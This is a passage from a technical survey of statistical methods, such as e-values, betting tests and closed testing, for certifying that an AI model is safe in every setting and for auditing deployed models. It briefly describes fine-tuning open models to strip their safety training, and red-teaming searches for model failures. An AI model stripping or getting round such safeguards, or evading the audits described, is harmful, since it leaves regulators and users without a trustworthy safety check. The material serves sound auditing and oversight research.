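To certify all ten settings, the tester runs a separate e-process in each. A setting passes when its e-process first reaches 1/α, which is 20 in the running example. The tester certifies the composite claim once every setting has passed, even if one passed in March and another in June.

The proof combines Berger's argument with Ville's inequality. Suppose that the composite claim is false because setting 7 is unsafe. The tester can certify the system only if the evidence in setting 7 reaches 1/α at some point, so

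P(all ten settings ever pass) ≤ P(setting 7 ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

As with Berger's original rule, the tester does not need to correct for the number of settings, and results from different settings can depend on one another. The tester also does not need to correct for how many times they check the results.

If the assistant fails 0.2% of the time in every setting and the tester bets on that rate, this method needs less than half as many tests on average as the fixed design. But the tester cannot know in advance how many tests the slowest setting will need. If the settings are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 54% within 1,177 tests each and 91% within 1,981 tests each. The fixed design never needs more than 1,312 tests per setting.

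A setting that has passed keeps its pass even if a later failure brings its evidence back below 20, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, call a method *always-valid* if the tester may use the highest value the evidence has reached so far. This maximum is not itself an e-value, so although the tester can compare it with 20, averaging it with the evidence from other settings may break the error guarantee.

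Another valid method is to track the smallest of the ten e-processes. The smallest value is never higher than the evidence in setting 7, so if setting 7 is unsafe, the expected value of the smallest is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. The smallest is therefore an e-process for the unsafe-somewhere null. However, the comparison with a gambler no longer holds at each step. When the smallest value belongs to a safe setting, the next test in that setting raises it on average, even though setting 7 is unsafe. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) defines an e-process by its expected value when the tester stops, and treats evidence that never grows on average at any step as a separate, stricter concept.

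Certifying only when the smallest value reaches 20 can take longer, because every setting must be at 20 or above at the same time. Suppose results keep arriving from all ten settings at the same pace during a limited release of the assistant. Setting 3 passes at test 373, then fails at tests 400 and 450. If the last of the other settings passes at test 574, a tester who records each pass can certify the system then. A tester who follows the smallest value has to wait until setting 3 is back at 20, at test 775 if there are no more failures. The two methods give the same answer if the tester stops testing each setting as soon as it passes. The smallest value is useful for reporting progress before all the settings have passed.

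### What an adaptive choice of settings requires

Testers may use the results from all ten settings to decide where to test next. The evidence in each setting must then be valid given the results from every setting, not only its own. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for such tests. When an unsafe setting is tested, the expected multiplier on its evidence must be at most 1, given all earlier results and the choice of setting. The evidence in settings not tested in that round must stay the same.

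To see how this can go wrong, suppose that schools and banks share a list of prompts, and the assistant fails on the same 1% of them in both settings. The tester runs each prompt in the school setting first, then runs in the bank setting only the prompts that passed. The bank setting will have a perfect record and pass, although its failure rate is at the limit. A new prompt from the list has a 1% chance of failing given only the bank's earlier results, but a prompt that the tester runs in the bank setting has no chance of failing given the school's results.

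The tester can avoid this problem by choosing the setting first and then drawing a new prompt for it at random. Lin and colleagues allow any dependence among the results that different settings would give in the same round, because the tester sees only one of those results and draws a new prompt in the next round.

### Why products and averages do not certify every setting

Suppose a system has only two settings, and the tester has an e-value of 400 for setting A and 0.5 for setting B. Their product is 200 and their average is about 200, both far above 20. But the tester cannot certify the system, because the results provide no evidence that setting B is safe. An e-value below 1 is, if anything, slight evidence that the setting is unsafe.

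The product and the average are evidence against a different null hypothesis, that A and B are both unsafe. Rejecting it shows that at least one of them is safe. Vovk and Wang proved that the average of several e-values is an e-value if all the null hypotheses are true, however the e-values depend on one another. They also showed that no other method with this guarantee that treats the e-values alike gives a larger result, except where that result is at most 1 and so provides no evidence. If the e-values are independent, their product is also valid, and it is the best choice when each of them is at least 1. These theorems are about combining evidence against a single hypothesis, but a tester who wants to certify every setting has a separate hypothesis for each.

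In the running example, this mistake can make false certification almost certain. Suppose nine settings have a failure rate of 0.2% and the tenth has a rate of 2%, twice the limit. The tester bets on 0.2% in every setting, tests all ten equally and multiplies the evidence. The nine safe settings raise the product faster than the tenth lowers it, so the product typically reaches 20 after about 160 tests in each setting, and is certain to reach 20 if testing continues. The average also reaches 20 eventually, because the evidence in the safe settings keeps growing.

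The tester can do no better than the smallest e-value when testing the null hypothesis that at least one setting is unsafe. If only one setting is unsafe, the e-values of the others may be arbitrarily large. A combined value that rose with them could exceed 1 on average, so a valid combined value can never be larger than the smallest e-value, except where the combined value is too small to be useful.

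Statisticians are right to average evidence when they want to show only that at least one of several hypotheses is false. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) compares one model with each of its rivals and averages the evidence from the comparisons. A high average rejects the claim that every pairwise hypothesis about that model is true, which is enough to drop the model from a list of the best.

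*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) explains that pooling can quickly show that at least one setting is safe, but cannot speed up the evidence about a particular setting. If the assistant fails 0.2% of the time in all ten settings, the product of the evidence typically reaches 20 after 62 tests in each, which is enough to show that at least one is safe. The other nine settings provide no information about whether setting 3 is safe, so the evidence about setting 3 can grow only as fast as its own tests allow.

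### Counting and naming safe settings

Averages are useful when the developer claims that only some of the settings are safe. *Catch me if you can* (Gablenz and Sabatti, 2023) shows how to use e-values to test the claim that at least u of K hypotheses are false, which Benjamini and Heller had studied using p-values. To test whether at least u of K settings are safe, the tester averages the K − u + 1 smallest e-values and makes the claim if the result is at least 1/α.

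If fewer than u settings are safe, at least K − u + 1 are unsafe. The average of the K − u + 1 smallest e-values is then no larger than the average over any K − u + 1 unsafe settings, which has an expected value of at most 1. This proof works under any dependence between settings. To claim that all K settings are safe, the tester uses only the smallest e-value. To claim that at least nine of ten are safe, the tester averages the two smallest. If they are 0.5 and 39.5, the average is 20, and the developer can make the claim.

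Dey and colleagues point out that this method can be very cautious when applied to thousands of genetic variants. Most variants have no effect in any study, and for these the average of the smallest e-values is usually far below 1. Their own method, e-Filter, first sets aside variants that look unpromising. In their genetics simulation, it had nearly 20% more power than the Bonferroni method, and neither method exceeded the permitted rate of false findings. e-Filter could help someone screening thousands of systems, but it has little to offer a developer with only one to certify.

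Hartog and Lei use *closed testing*, a method from 1976, to identify the safe settings. Before naming setting 3 as safe, the tester must consider every group of settings that includes it and, for each group, reject the hypothesis that all its settings are unsafe. With ten settings, there are 512 such groups. The tester rejects the hypothesis for a group if the average of its e-values is at least 20.

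This controls the familywise error rate because the tester can certify an unsafe setting as safe only after rejecting the hypothesis for the group of all unsafe settings. That hypothesis is true, so the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%. The tester does not need to know which settings are in that group. The tester also does not have to check all 512 averages, because the hardest groups to reject are those that combine setting 3 with the settings that have the least evidence.

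Suppose that the tester bets on a failure rate of zero, so that one failure reduces a setting's evidence to nothing. The table compares the number of clean tests that each of the other settings needs, if they all have records of the same length, with the number under Holm's procedure for p-values:

| Settings with a failure | Clean tests in each other setting: averaged e-values | Clean tests in each other setting: Holm |
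|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 528 |
| 1 | 368 | 528 |
| 2 | 408 | 528 |
| 5 | 477 | 528 |
| 9 | 528 | 528 |

With 299 clean tests in each of the ten settings, the developer can name all ten as safe, as under Berger's rule. If one setting fails, the developer can name the other nine after 368 clean tests in each. Trying to name all ten and then falling back on fewer does not raise the error rate, because closed testing covers both cases. Trying Berger's rule first and then falling back on Holm's procedure does raise it.

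Hartog and Lei prove that averaging names at least as many settings as the Bonferroni version that uses 1/e as the p-value. But they warn that ordinary p-values may be much more powerful than e-values if the tester fixes the sample size in advance. After one failure in 1,000 tests, the evidence in Wald's test is about 620, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.16%, while the ordinary p-value is 0.05%. Hartog and Lei conclude that in such cases the gain from averaging does not generally make up for the weaker evidence from each setting.

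E-values also give some protection to a developer who chooses the level after seeing the data. Suppose that certifying an unsafe setting as safe carries a penalty of 1/α, where α is the reported level, so the penalty is 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. Hartog and Lei prove that the average penalty is at most 1 however the developer chooses the level, whereas under Holm's procedure it can be infinite. Their result applies to the e-values when testing stops, so a developer who goes back to an earlier, higher value has to fix the level beforehand.

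A developer can name more settings by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of the named settings that are unsafe. Ruodu Wang and Ramdas proposed the *e-BH* procedure for this. The tester sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and names the top k settings. With ten settings, naming all ten requires e-values of at least 20, naming nine requires 22.2 and naming only one requires 200. Nine settings with e-values of 23 are enough, while closed testing would require nearly 40 from each if the tenth setting had almost no evidence.

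Lin and colleagues apply e-BH after every test and focus on the settings that seem most likely to pass soon. Their tester stops testing a setting once it is on the list of those that passed, so no setting drops off later. The false discovery rate stays at or below 5% no matter when testing ends.

A false discovery rate of 5% is a weak guarantee for a school or a bank that relies on the list of settings declared safe. With ten settings, five of them unsafe, and the worst possible dependence between them, e-BH can put an unsafe setting on the list 15% of the time. e-BH is therefore better suited to choosing settings for further testing than to certifying them for release. If the developer will accept only a certificate for all ten settings, choosing the easiest settings first does not reduce the total number of tests, since every setting has to pass.

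### The PEAK test

Cho and colleagues' PEAK method tests several streams of data together. Each hypothesis assigns an average to every stream, such as a failure rate to each of ten settings. To test a hypothesis, the tester places a separate series of bets against each stream's assumed average, then averages the resulting evidence across the streams. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the result reaches 1/α.

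Averaging is valid here because an explanation is a single hypothesis about all the streams. To claim that setting 3 is safe, the tester has to rule out every explanation in which that setting's failure rate is at or above the limit. The chance of ever ruling out the true explanation is at most α, so the probability that all the tester's claims are correct is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds whatever rule the tester uses to choose the next stream.

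This makes PEAK suitable for naming settings, but it is slower than separate tests at certifying all of them. When the tester checks whether setting 3 is safe, they have to allow for the other nine settings having the failure rates that best fit their results. Bets against those rates earn very little, so setting 3 has to supply almost all the evidence. It needs nearly 200 to bring the average over ten settings to 20. Under the rule for the composite claim, 20 in each setting is enough.

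Cho and colleagues compared methods for deciding whether each of four simulated streams had an average above or below 0.5. The true averages were 0.29, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.71. When every result was 0 or 1, PEAK needed 1,678 observations on average, while three methods that split α among the streams needed 1,687, 2,241 and 4,796. When the results varied less, PEAK needed 726 and the fastest of the other methods needed 479. None of the methods reached a wrong conclusion in 100 simulated runs.

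They also reanalysed data on 37 users of an app that encourages walking. Using a level of 30% because the effects were weak, PEAK identified eight users who walked more after the app's prompts. Ending the trial for those users at that point would have saved about 10% of all observations.

PEAK is a poor choice for a limit of 1% because its stakes are too small at that limit. Its stake is the difference between the assumed average and the running estimate, divided by a constant that Cho and colleagues set at 0.26. After a clean record, the stake against a rate of 1% is 0.01/0.26, or 0.038, compared with 0.808 in Wald's test. The evidence for one setting would reach 20 only after about 7,800 clean tests. However, choosing stakes this way lets a computer easily rule out whole regions of explanations at once, whereas earlier betting methods had to check a grid of possible averages that grows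 exponentially with the number of streams.

### Whether the threshold is too high

Some statisticians object that a threshold of 1/α is too cautious. Blier-Wong and Wang (2024) point out in *Improved thresholds for e-values* that an e-value reaches this threshold with probability exactly α only if it equals 1/α with that probability and is otherwise zero. Few e-values have this distribution. For example, if the tester bets on 0.2% but looks at the evidence only once, after 373 tests, a setting at the limit passes 2.4% of the time, although the developer was willing to accept 5%.

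Blier-Wong and Wang calculated lower thresholds for e-values whose distribution has a known shape. If the distribution is smooth and has a single peak, the tester can roughly halve the threshold, from 20 to 10 at the 5% level. If the logarithm of the e-value has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the tester can divide the threshold by about 2.7, to 7.4. They suggest using these thresholds when an e-value is too complicated for anyone to work out its exact distribution.

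Neither threshold is safe in the running example. The evidence after a fixed number of tests depends only on the number of failures, so it can take only a few widely separated values. With a threshold of 10, a tester who checks the evidence once, after 287 tests, certifies a setting at the limit 5.6% of the time. If the tester checks after every test and stops when the evidence reaches 10, the chance of false certification rises to almost 10%. Blier-Wong and Wang note that stopping an e-process when it reaches the threshold can produce the extreme kind of e-value for which 1/α is exactly right.

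A maximum number of tests is a better reason to lower the threshold. Ville's inequality allows for a tester who never stops, so some of the permitted error remains unused if testing has to end. Dubey and Huo studied a simulated cancer trial with ten groups of at most 31 patients each. The null hypothesis was that 5% of patients respond to the drug, and the alternative was 25%. Each response multiplied the evidence by five, so the evidence often jumped far past the threshold. With a threshold of 20, the trial used only a third to two fifths of the permitted error. Dubey and Huo calculated lower thresholds for the planned maximum, with reductions of 40% to 52%. Across 41 versions of the trial, their method typically needed 31% fewer patient results than planned looks with a Bonferroni correction.

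The possible saving is smaller in the running example because a clean result raises the evidence by less than 1%, so it cannot push the evidence far past the threshold. A tester who will run at most 810 tests in a setting can lower the threshold from 20 to 17. The chance of false certification is then 4.9%, and a setting without failures passes after 353 tests instead of 373. The tester has to keep to the maximum, as with the planned looks in a clinical trial. Testing without a limit at a threshold of 17 would raise the chance of false certification to nearly 5.9%.

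## 2021 to 2026: watching many settings for a failure

Auditors also watch systems that are already in use. They usually presume that the system is safe in every setting (the safe-everywhere null) and raise an alarm when the evidence against this is strong enough, so α now limits the chance of a false alarm. From about 2021, researchers used bets to build alarms that an auditor can check after every result for as long as the system runs. Although averaging or multiplying the evidence from ten settings cannot certify them all, either can support an alarm, because all ten bets are against true hypotheses under the safe-everywhere null.

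### Alarms for unfairness and changed behaviour

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Ben Chugg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether a model treats groups of people alike on average. The auditor turns each observation into a number Z between −1 and 1 that averages zero if the model is fair. For a lending model, Z could be the difference between its scores for two applicants from different groups. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) restates the method and builds on it. After each observation the auditor multiplies the evidence by 1 + λZ. The stake λ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the auditor can bet on unfairness in either direction. An algorithm called the online Newton step moves λ towards the value that would have produced the most evidence so far.

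Chugg and colleagues' main result concerns the wait for an alarm. If the true average of Z is Δ, the expected number of observations is at most proportional to

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(αΔ²)).

Halving the unfairness makes the wait to detect it slightly more than four times as long, while a stricter significance level adds little. The method uses Bonferroni's correction to watch k groups.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a language model with an earlier version of itself. They imagine a regulator who has certified a model and can later reach it only through the developer's interface. The regulator puts each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, tries to tell the versions apart. If the certified version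 scores b and the current one b′, the regulator multiplies the evidence by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).

If the versions behave alike, the two φ terms are equal on average and the expected multiplier is 1. A regulator who wants to ignore small changes can divide each multiplier by eᵈ, where d is the largest difference they will tolerate. The expected multiplier is then at most (1 + d)/eᵈ, which never exceeds 1.

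Richter and colleagues tried the test at the 5% level, with no tolerance, on three open models: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They trained each model further to remove its safety training and saved ten altered versions. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself over 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They ran this comparison only 24 times per model, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm. The proof therefore supports the 5% guarantee better than the experiment does.

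An alarm that responds to any change also goes off when a model becomes less toxic. The regulator can learn from it that the certificate may be out of date, but not whether the new version is safe. In a preprint with the same title, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) suggested using the test as an inexpensive warning that triggers a full evaluation.

### Four ways to combine the evidence

Bharti and colleagues consider an auditor who watches k streams of results, such as a hospital's X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Every stream produces one result per round. Z measures how far a result departs from the intended behaviour, and the null hypothesis is that Z averages zero in all k streams. The auditor bets on each stream separately, as Chugg and colleagues do, and then combines the evidence from all k streams.

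With k streams, the usual rule is to raise an alarm when the largest amount reaches k/α, which is 200 for ten streams at the 5% level. This is Bonferroni's correction, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α.

The auditor can instead average the k amounts and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. An average of e-values for true hypotheses is also an e-value, so the alarm is valid even if the streams are dependent. This rule is never slower than the usual one. For example, with ten streams and α = 0.05, the average is at least 20 by the time any one stream reaches 200.

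Multiplying the amounts also gives a valid alarm at 1/α, but only if the streams are independent. The expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values when the results in a round are independent, but can be much larger when they are not. Bharti and colleagues use this equality in their proof, although their problem description does not require independent streams.

The difference is large in the running example. Suppose an auditor bets that each setting has a failure rate of 5%, against the hypothesis that it is at the 1% limit. Each failure multiplies a setting's evidence by 5, and each clean result multiplies it by 0.96. Suppose also that all ten settings are exactly at the limit and share their prompts, so that they always fail in the same round. One such round multiplies the product by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. If it comes within the first 32 rounds, the product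 passes 20 and the auditor raises a false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at least 27%.

The fourth rule, which Bharti and colleagues propose and call the balanced test, adds half the average to half the product. The sum is a valid measure of evidence whenever both parts are, so, like the product, it needs independent streams. It reaches 20 by the time either the average or the product reaches 40, so the auditor never waits much longer than under the better of the two.

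### How long each rule takes

The table gives the part of Bharti and colleagues' upper bounds that dominates when there are many streams and α is very small. The bounds are in rounds, and the table leaves out constants and the size of the deviation.

| Rule | One bad stream | All k streams bad |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
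| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

If every stream is bad, the product combines evidence from all of them, while the maximum uses only the strongest. If only one stream is bad, the product accumulates the small losses from betting on the other k − 1 before the algorithm learns to stake almost nothing on them. Bharti and colleagues also tried two ways of betting on all the streams jointly. One learns a separate stake for each stream within a single bet, and its bound is k times the maximum rule's. The other learns which streams to bet on and has the same bound as the maximum rule.

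The table's entry of (1/k) ln(1/α) makes the product look better than it is at ordinary levels, because it omits another term in the full bound, (1/Δ²) ln(1/Δ²). That term does not shrink as streams are added, since a separate stake still has to be learned for each stream. For a deviation of 0.1 and a level of 1%, it is about 460 before constants. The term that depends on α is also about 460 for one stream, but for 250 streams it falls to about 2, a tiny part of the full bound.

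The bounds are also far above the detection times Bharti and colleagues measured, so they are useful for comparing how the rules scale but not for planning an audit. With the constants from their proof, the maximum rule's bound for 250 streams at the 1% level is about 285,000 rounds when the largest deviation is 0.1. In a simulation with those values, the rule raised an alarm in under 200 rounds when 30% of the streams were bad.

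That simulation had 1,000 runs. In each bad stream the average was 0.1 away from zero, and in the rest it was exactly zero. With 75% of the streams bad, the product and the balanced test raised an alarm within about 50 rounds, ahead of the others. With 30% bad, all the rules took roughly 140 to 200 rounds. The product first sank towards zero, then rose steeply near round 160.

In the third case, few streams were bad. The maximum, the average and the balanced test were about equally fast, while the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 rounds. The paper gives the share of bad streams as 5% when describing the simulation and 1% when discussing the results, and the text of the appendix gives neither figure. The product's failure is consistent with either. With 5% of the streams bad, it would need roughly 960 rounds, about six times as many as with 30%, to gain the same amount, and the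 other streams would lose more in that time.

### Ten kinds of medical image

Bharti and colleagues then audited ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images without training on the particular task. They tested it on ten groups of images, such as brain CT scans and mammograms, at the 1% significance level. Z was the model's prediction minus the correct label, which was 1 for disease and 0 for none. The null hypothesis was that the predictions match the labels on average in every group.

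| Group | Average of Z |
|---|---|
| Brain CT | 0.31 |
| Covid-19 X-ray | 0.28 |
| Colon pathology | 0.09 |
| Brain MRI | 0.07 |
| Lung pathology | 0.00 |
| Retinal scan | −0.04 |
| Breast ultrasound | −0.07 |
| Colon endoscopy | −0.10 |
| Mammogram | −0.19 |
| Covid-19 CT | −0.30 |

In eight of the ten groups, the average was at least 0.05 away from zero. The product and the balanced test raised an alarm soonest, as the theory predicts when most streams are bad. The auditor needs separate groups because the mean of the ten group averages is only 0.005. An audit that pooled the groups equally would find almost no bias, even though the model overstates disease in brain CT scans by 31 percentage points and understates Covid-19 in CT scans by 30.

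To create a case with one bad group, Bharti and colleagues corrected the predictions in every group except colon endoscopy, where the average stayed at about −0.09. The maximum and average tests were now fastest, and the balanced test nearly matched them. The experiments support the claim that the balanced test comes close to the best rule whether few or many groups are bad, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that it rejects faster than all the others. It may still be useful to an auditor who does not know how many bad groups to expect.

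A model can pass this test with inaccurate predictions. If it overstates the risk for half its patients and understates it for the rest by the same amount, its average error is zero. An alarm may also be weak evidence of danger, because hardly any real model has an average error of exactly zero and a long enough audit will detect even a trivial bias.

### Changing the alarm for a safety limit

For a safety limit, only failures above the limit should raise an alarm. In the medical example, an auditor who worries only about missed disease would look for negative averages and ignore the brain CT scans. In the running example the auditor sets Z = X − ε, where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean result. The null hypothesis becomes that Z averages zero or less in every setting. The expected multiplier in a setting with failure rate p is

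1 + λ(p − ε).

This is at most 1 for every safe failure rate only if λ is never negative. An auditor who kept the negative stakes would be betting that the assistant is safer than required, and would eventually raise an alarm about a safe setting that fails 0.2% of the time. With only positive stakes, the evidence in a setting below the limit shrinks on average instead of staying level. Ville's inequality still applies, so all four rules remain valid under the same conditions as before.

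The maximum stake also has to change. A cap of 1/2 makes sense when Z can fall to −1, but here Z never falls below −0.01, so the auditor can stake up to 1/ε, or 100, without going into debt. A bet on a failure rate of 5% uses a stake of about 4. With the cap at 1/2, a failure multiplies the evidence by only 1.5. If a setting fails 5% of the time, the evidence then takes about 345 tests to reach 200, compared with about 128 at a stake of 4.

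The next table gives the approximate number of rounds before an alarm when the auditor bets on 5% in every setting. A round is one test in each of the ten settings. The figures ignore random variation, which often makes the maximum and the average trigger an alarm sooner when all ten settings are bad.

| Rule | One setting at 5%, nine at 0.2% | All ten at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 128 | 128 |
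| Average | 128 | 73 |
| Product | usually never | 7 |
| Balanced | 145 | 9 |

The product does worse here than in Bharti and colleagues' simulation because the bets on the nine safe settings keep losing. In each round, the bad setting multiplies the expected product by 1.16 and the nine safe ones together multiply it by 0.74, so it falls by about 14%. If the settings are independent, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even though one setting fails at five times the limit. Reducing the stakes in settings with few failures would make these losses smaller but not eliminate them.

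The average is the better default for a safety alarm. It works even when results from different settings are dependent, as they probably are when the settings share a model, prompts and a judge. An auditor who knew which setting to watch would need about 73 tests there, and watching all ten settings adds only 55 rounds. The balanced test would be much quicker if the assistant failed 5% of the time in every setting, but failures that widespread are the easiest to notice without a test.

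An alarm from the average shows only that some setting is unsafe. If one setting's evidence has reached 200, the auditor can also name that setting, and the chance of ever naming a safe one is at most 5%. A product can reach 20 even when no single setting has strong evidence against it, in which case the auditor doesn't know which setting to investigate.

### What the absence of an alarm supports

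An unsafe system may never trigger the alarm, even if testing continues forever. Suppose the system fails 2% of the time in one setting, twice the limit, and the auditor uses the maximum rule with a bet on 5%. That bet loses money over time, so the setting has at most a 24% chance of ever triggering the alarm. If the auditor instead spreads the stake over all failure rates above 1%, the alarm will eventually go off. But even an auditor who correctly bet on 2% would need about 1,350 tests in that setting on average.

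While no alarm goes off, the auditor can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in each setting by running a separate confidence sequence for each one. The bounds depend on how many results each setting has produced. Suppose no one has seen a failure in 1,000 checked results from schools or in 30 from banks. With evenly spread stakes, as in Robbins's method, the 95% bound is 0.45% for schools and 13.8% for banks. The alarm's silence doesn't distinguish between the two settings, although the results show that schools are within the 1% limit, while the failure rate in banks could still be more than ten times that limit.

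The largest of the ten bounds is a valid 95% bound on the worst failure rate. As with Berger's rule, the auditor needs no correction, because the largest bound can be too low only if the worst setting's own bound is too low. Publishing all ten bounds with 95% confidence that every one is correct does require a correction. The Bonferroni correction raises the bound for schools from 0.45% to 0.73%.

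The auditor can run the alarm and the test for a certificate on the same results, each at the full 5% level. An assistant is either safe everywhere or unsafe somewhere, so only one of the two errors is possible, except when the assistant's worst setting is exactly at the limit. Often there will be neither an alarm nor a certificate yet. Certifying takes many more tests than finding a bad setting, so an assistant that fails 0.2% of the time in all ten settings can go through thousands of tests without either.

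## 2022 to 2026: testing when the settings are not listed in advance

The methods described so far start from a list of settings. A developer who lists schools, banks and programmers may not think of programmers who write in Portuguese, and the assistant may fail for them. Testers look for such gaps by *adaptive testing*, in which they try some cases, see which ones come close to failing, and choose the next cases accordingly. The error guarantee can still hold when testers choose adaptively among listed settings, but here they also write the list as they test. From 2022, language models made this search much faster by writing test cases, and in 2026 statisticians worked out what testers can prove with it.

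### Searching for failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, paired a person with a language model in a tool called AdaTest. The person starts with a few tests on one topic, such as neutral statements about immigration that a program for detecting sentiment should not rate as negative. The search then goes round in a loop:

1. The tool puts about seven existing tests into a prompt, and a language model writes 25 to 150 similar ones.
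2. The tool runs the new tests and sorts them by how close each comes to failing.
3. The person reads the top few, throws out invalid ones and files the rest under topics and subtopics.
4. The tool uses the tests that the person kept to build the next prompt.

One participant began with "This is not good", which the program correctly rated negative. A few rounds later the participant reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the program rated positive with 94% confidence. Ten experts working in eight-minute sessions found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier template-based method. Among 24 people with no technical background, AdaTest gave about a tenfold improvement over writing tests by hand.

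For certification, it matters more that fixed tests had missed these failures. On two of the topics, CheckList's tests had found error rates of 4% and 0% in the same commercial program. The experts still found many errors there, some on sentences that differed only slightly from ones the program handled well. For example, the program rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. A second company's program passed every existing test on immigration, but one round of new suggestions exposed several failures.

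If a tester searches for failures and finds 40 in 200 tests, that does not mean the system fails 20% of the time, because the tester chose tests that seemed likely to fail. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. It may be stronger evidence of safety than passing 200 random tests if the tester is good at finding faults, but much weaker evidence if the tester kept looking in the wrong place.

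### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied how developers use such searches by reviewing 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including ones at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what the team should report.

The exercises varied greatly in effort. Two lasted six or seven months before release, while paid members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Under time pressure, these participants kept to topics where they could easily get a harmful answer, so the more difficult risks may have gone untested. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model.

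Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every possible risk would "verge on security theater", a show of protection. They still saw value in red-teaming, which in each of the six cases had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They recommended that reports name any important risk that the team knowingly left out of its search.

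### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou and colleagues turned this kind of search into a pair of statistical tests. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A *subgroup* is any set of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of all use (5% in their experiments). A *failure mode* is a subgroup whose average score is below a threshold q. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup, draws an input from it at random, scores the answer and uses the result to pick the next subgroup.

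The *model's null* is the hypothesis that no failure mode exists. It is a safe-everywhere null, but it covers every sufficiently large subgroup instead of a list of settings.

The *auditor's null* is the hypothesis that this particular search will succeed. Let S_t be the subgroup that the auditor picks at step t, and let V(S_t) be its true average score. The auditor's null states that there is a step τ, no later than step m, such that

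V(S_t) < q for every t ≥ τ.

The auditor tests the hypothesis that by step m the search has settled on failure modes and stays with them. The number m is the auditor's *budget*. If the auditor rejects the hypothesis, the system passes the audit.

Without a minimum share, a single bad prompt would count as a failure mode. Even with a minimum share, few systems can satisfy the model's null, because a subgroup can be any set of inputs, including all the prompts that the system gets wrong. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt and is wrong on 6% of prompts, those prompts form a subgroup with an accuracy of zero. At a threshold of 85%, errors on more than 0.75% of all inputs are enough to make the null false, because the auditor could combine them with correctly answered inputs to form a 5% subgroup with an accuracy below 85%. But an auditor can find such a subgroup only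 if the bad prompts have something recognisable in common.

### How the two tests work

The auditor tests both hypotheses by betting, as in Wald's test. To show that the system fails, the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is below the threshold. If the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy is 30%, a wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.70/0.15, or 4.7, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.30/0.85, or 0.35. Two wrong answers in a row raise the evidence from 1 to above 20, which is enough to report a failure at the 5% level. The auditor can revise the 30% before each new test.

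An auditor who is still learning where to look loses money on the early bets. Suppose that the first 40 tests land in good subgroups and 38 of the answers are correct. If the auditor then finds a subgroup with 30% accuracy, it takes about 52 more tests to recover the losses and reach $20. Zhou and colleagues solve this by dividing the starting dollar among bets that begin at different steps. If the auditor spreads it evenly over 250 possible starting points, the bet that begins at test 41 has only 1/250 of a dollar and must grow 5,000-fold to reach $20, but it does so in about 11 tests because it has no losses to recover.

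To show that the search has failed, the auditor makes the opposite bet, that accuracy is above the threshold. With a bet on 95%, each correct answer multiplies the evidence by 1.12, so 27 correct answers in a row are enough. The auditor cannot start this bet until the budget is used up.

Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test of the auditor's null can have useful power before the search budget runs out. Suppose the budget is 40 steps and the search has found nothing by step 30. Another search could have the same first 30 steps and find a failure mode at step 35. The auditor's null is true for the successful search and false for one that never succeeds, but the results up to step 30 have the same distribution in both. A test that wrongly rejects the null for a successful search at most 5% of the time must therefore also reject it by step 30 for an unsuccessful search at most 5% of the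 time. With a bet on 95%, the earliest possible pass comes at test 66.

The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, because a search can settle on a failure mode only if one exists. The auditor can therefore run each test at the full 5% level, as with an alarm and a certificate on the same results.

However, both hypotheses are false when the system has a failure mode that the search misses. Zhou and colleagues proved that the hypotheses become exact opposites, as the budget grows without limit, if the search is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that it eventually settles on subgroups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. Passing such an audit would then certify the system everywhere except in subgroups below the minimum share.

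Consistency describes a search that never ends, so an auditor cannot use it to determine how many tests are enough. Under a strict reading, it also excludes an auditor who always uses a fixed share of tests for random exploration, because some of those tests will land in good subgroups. In one of Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, the automated auditor explored randomly 5% of the time.

### Chemistry questions and clinical notes

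Zhou and colleagues tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They did not test a real model. Instead, they gave each kind of question a probability of a correct answer and simulated the results. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at least 85%, the threshold. In chemistry it was 92–96% for the sound system, and three faulty versions had this planted failure:

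| Planted failure | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Small | 60–77% |
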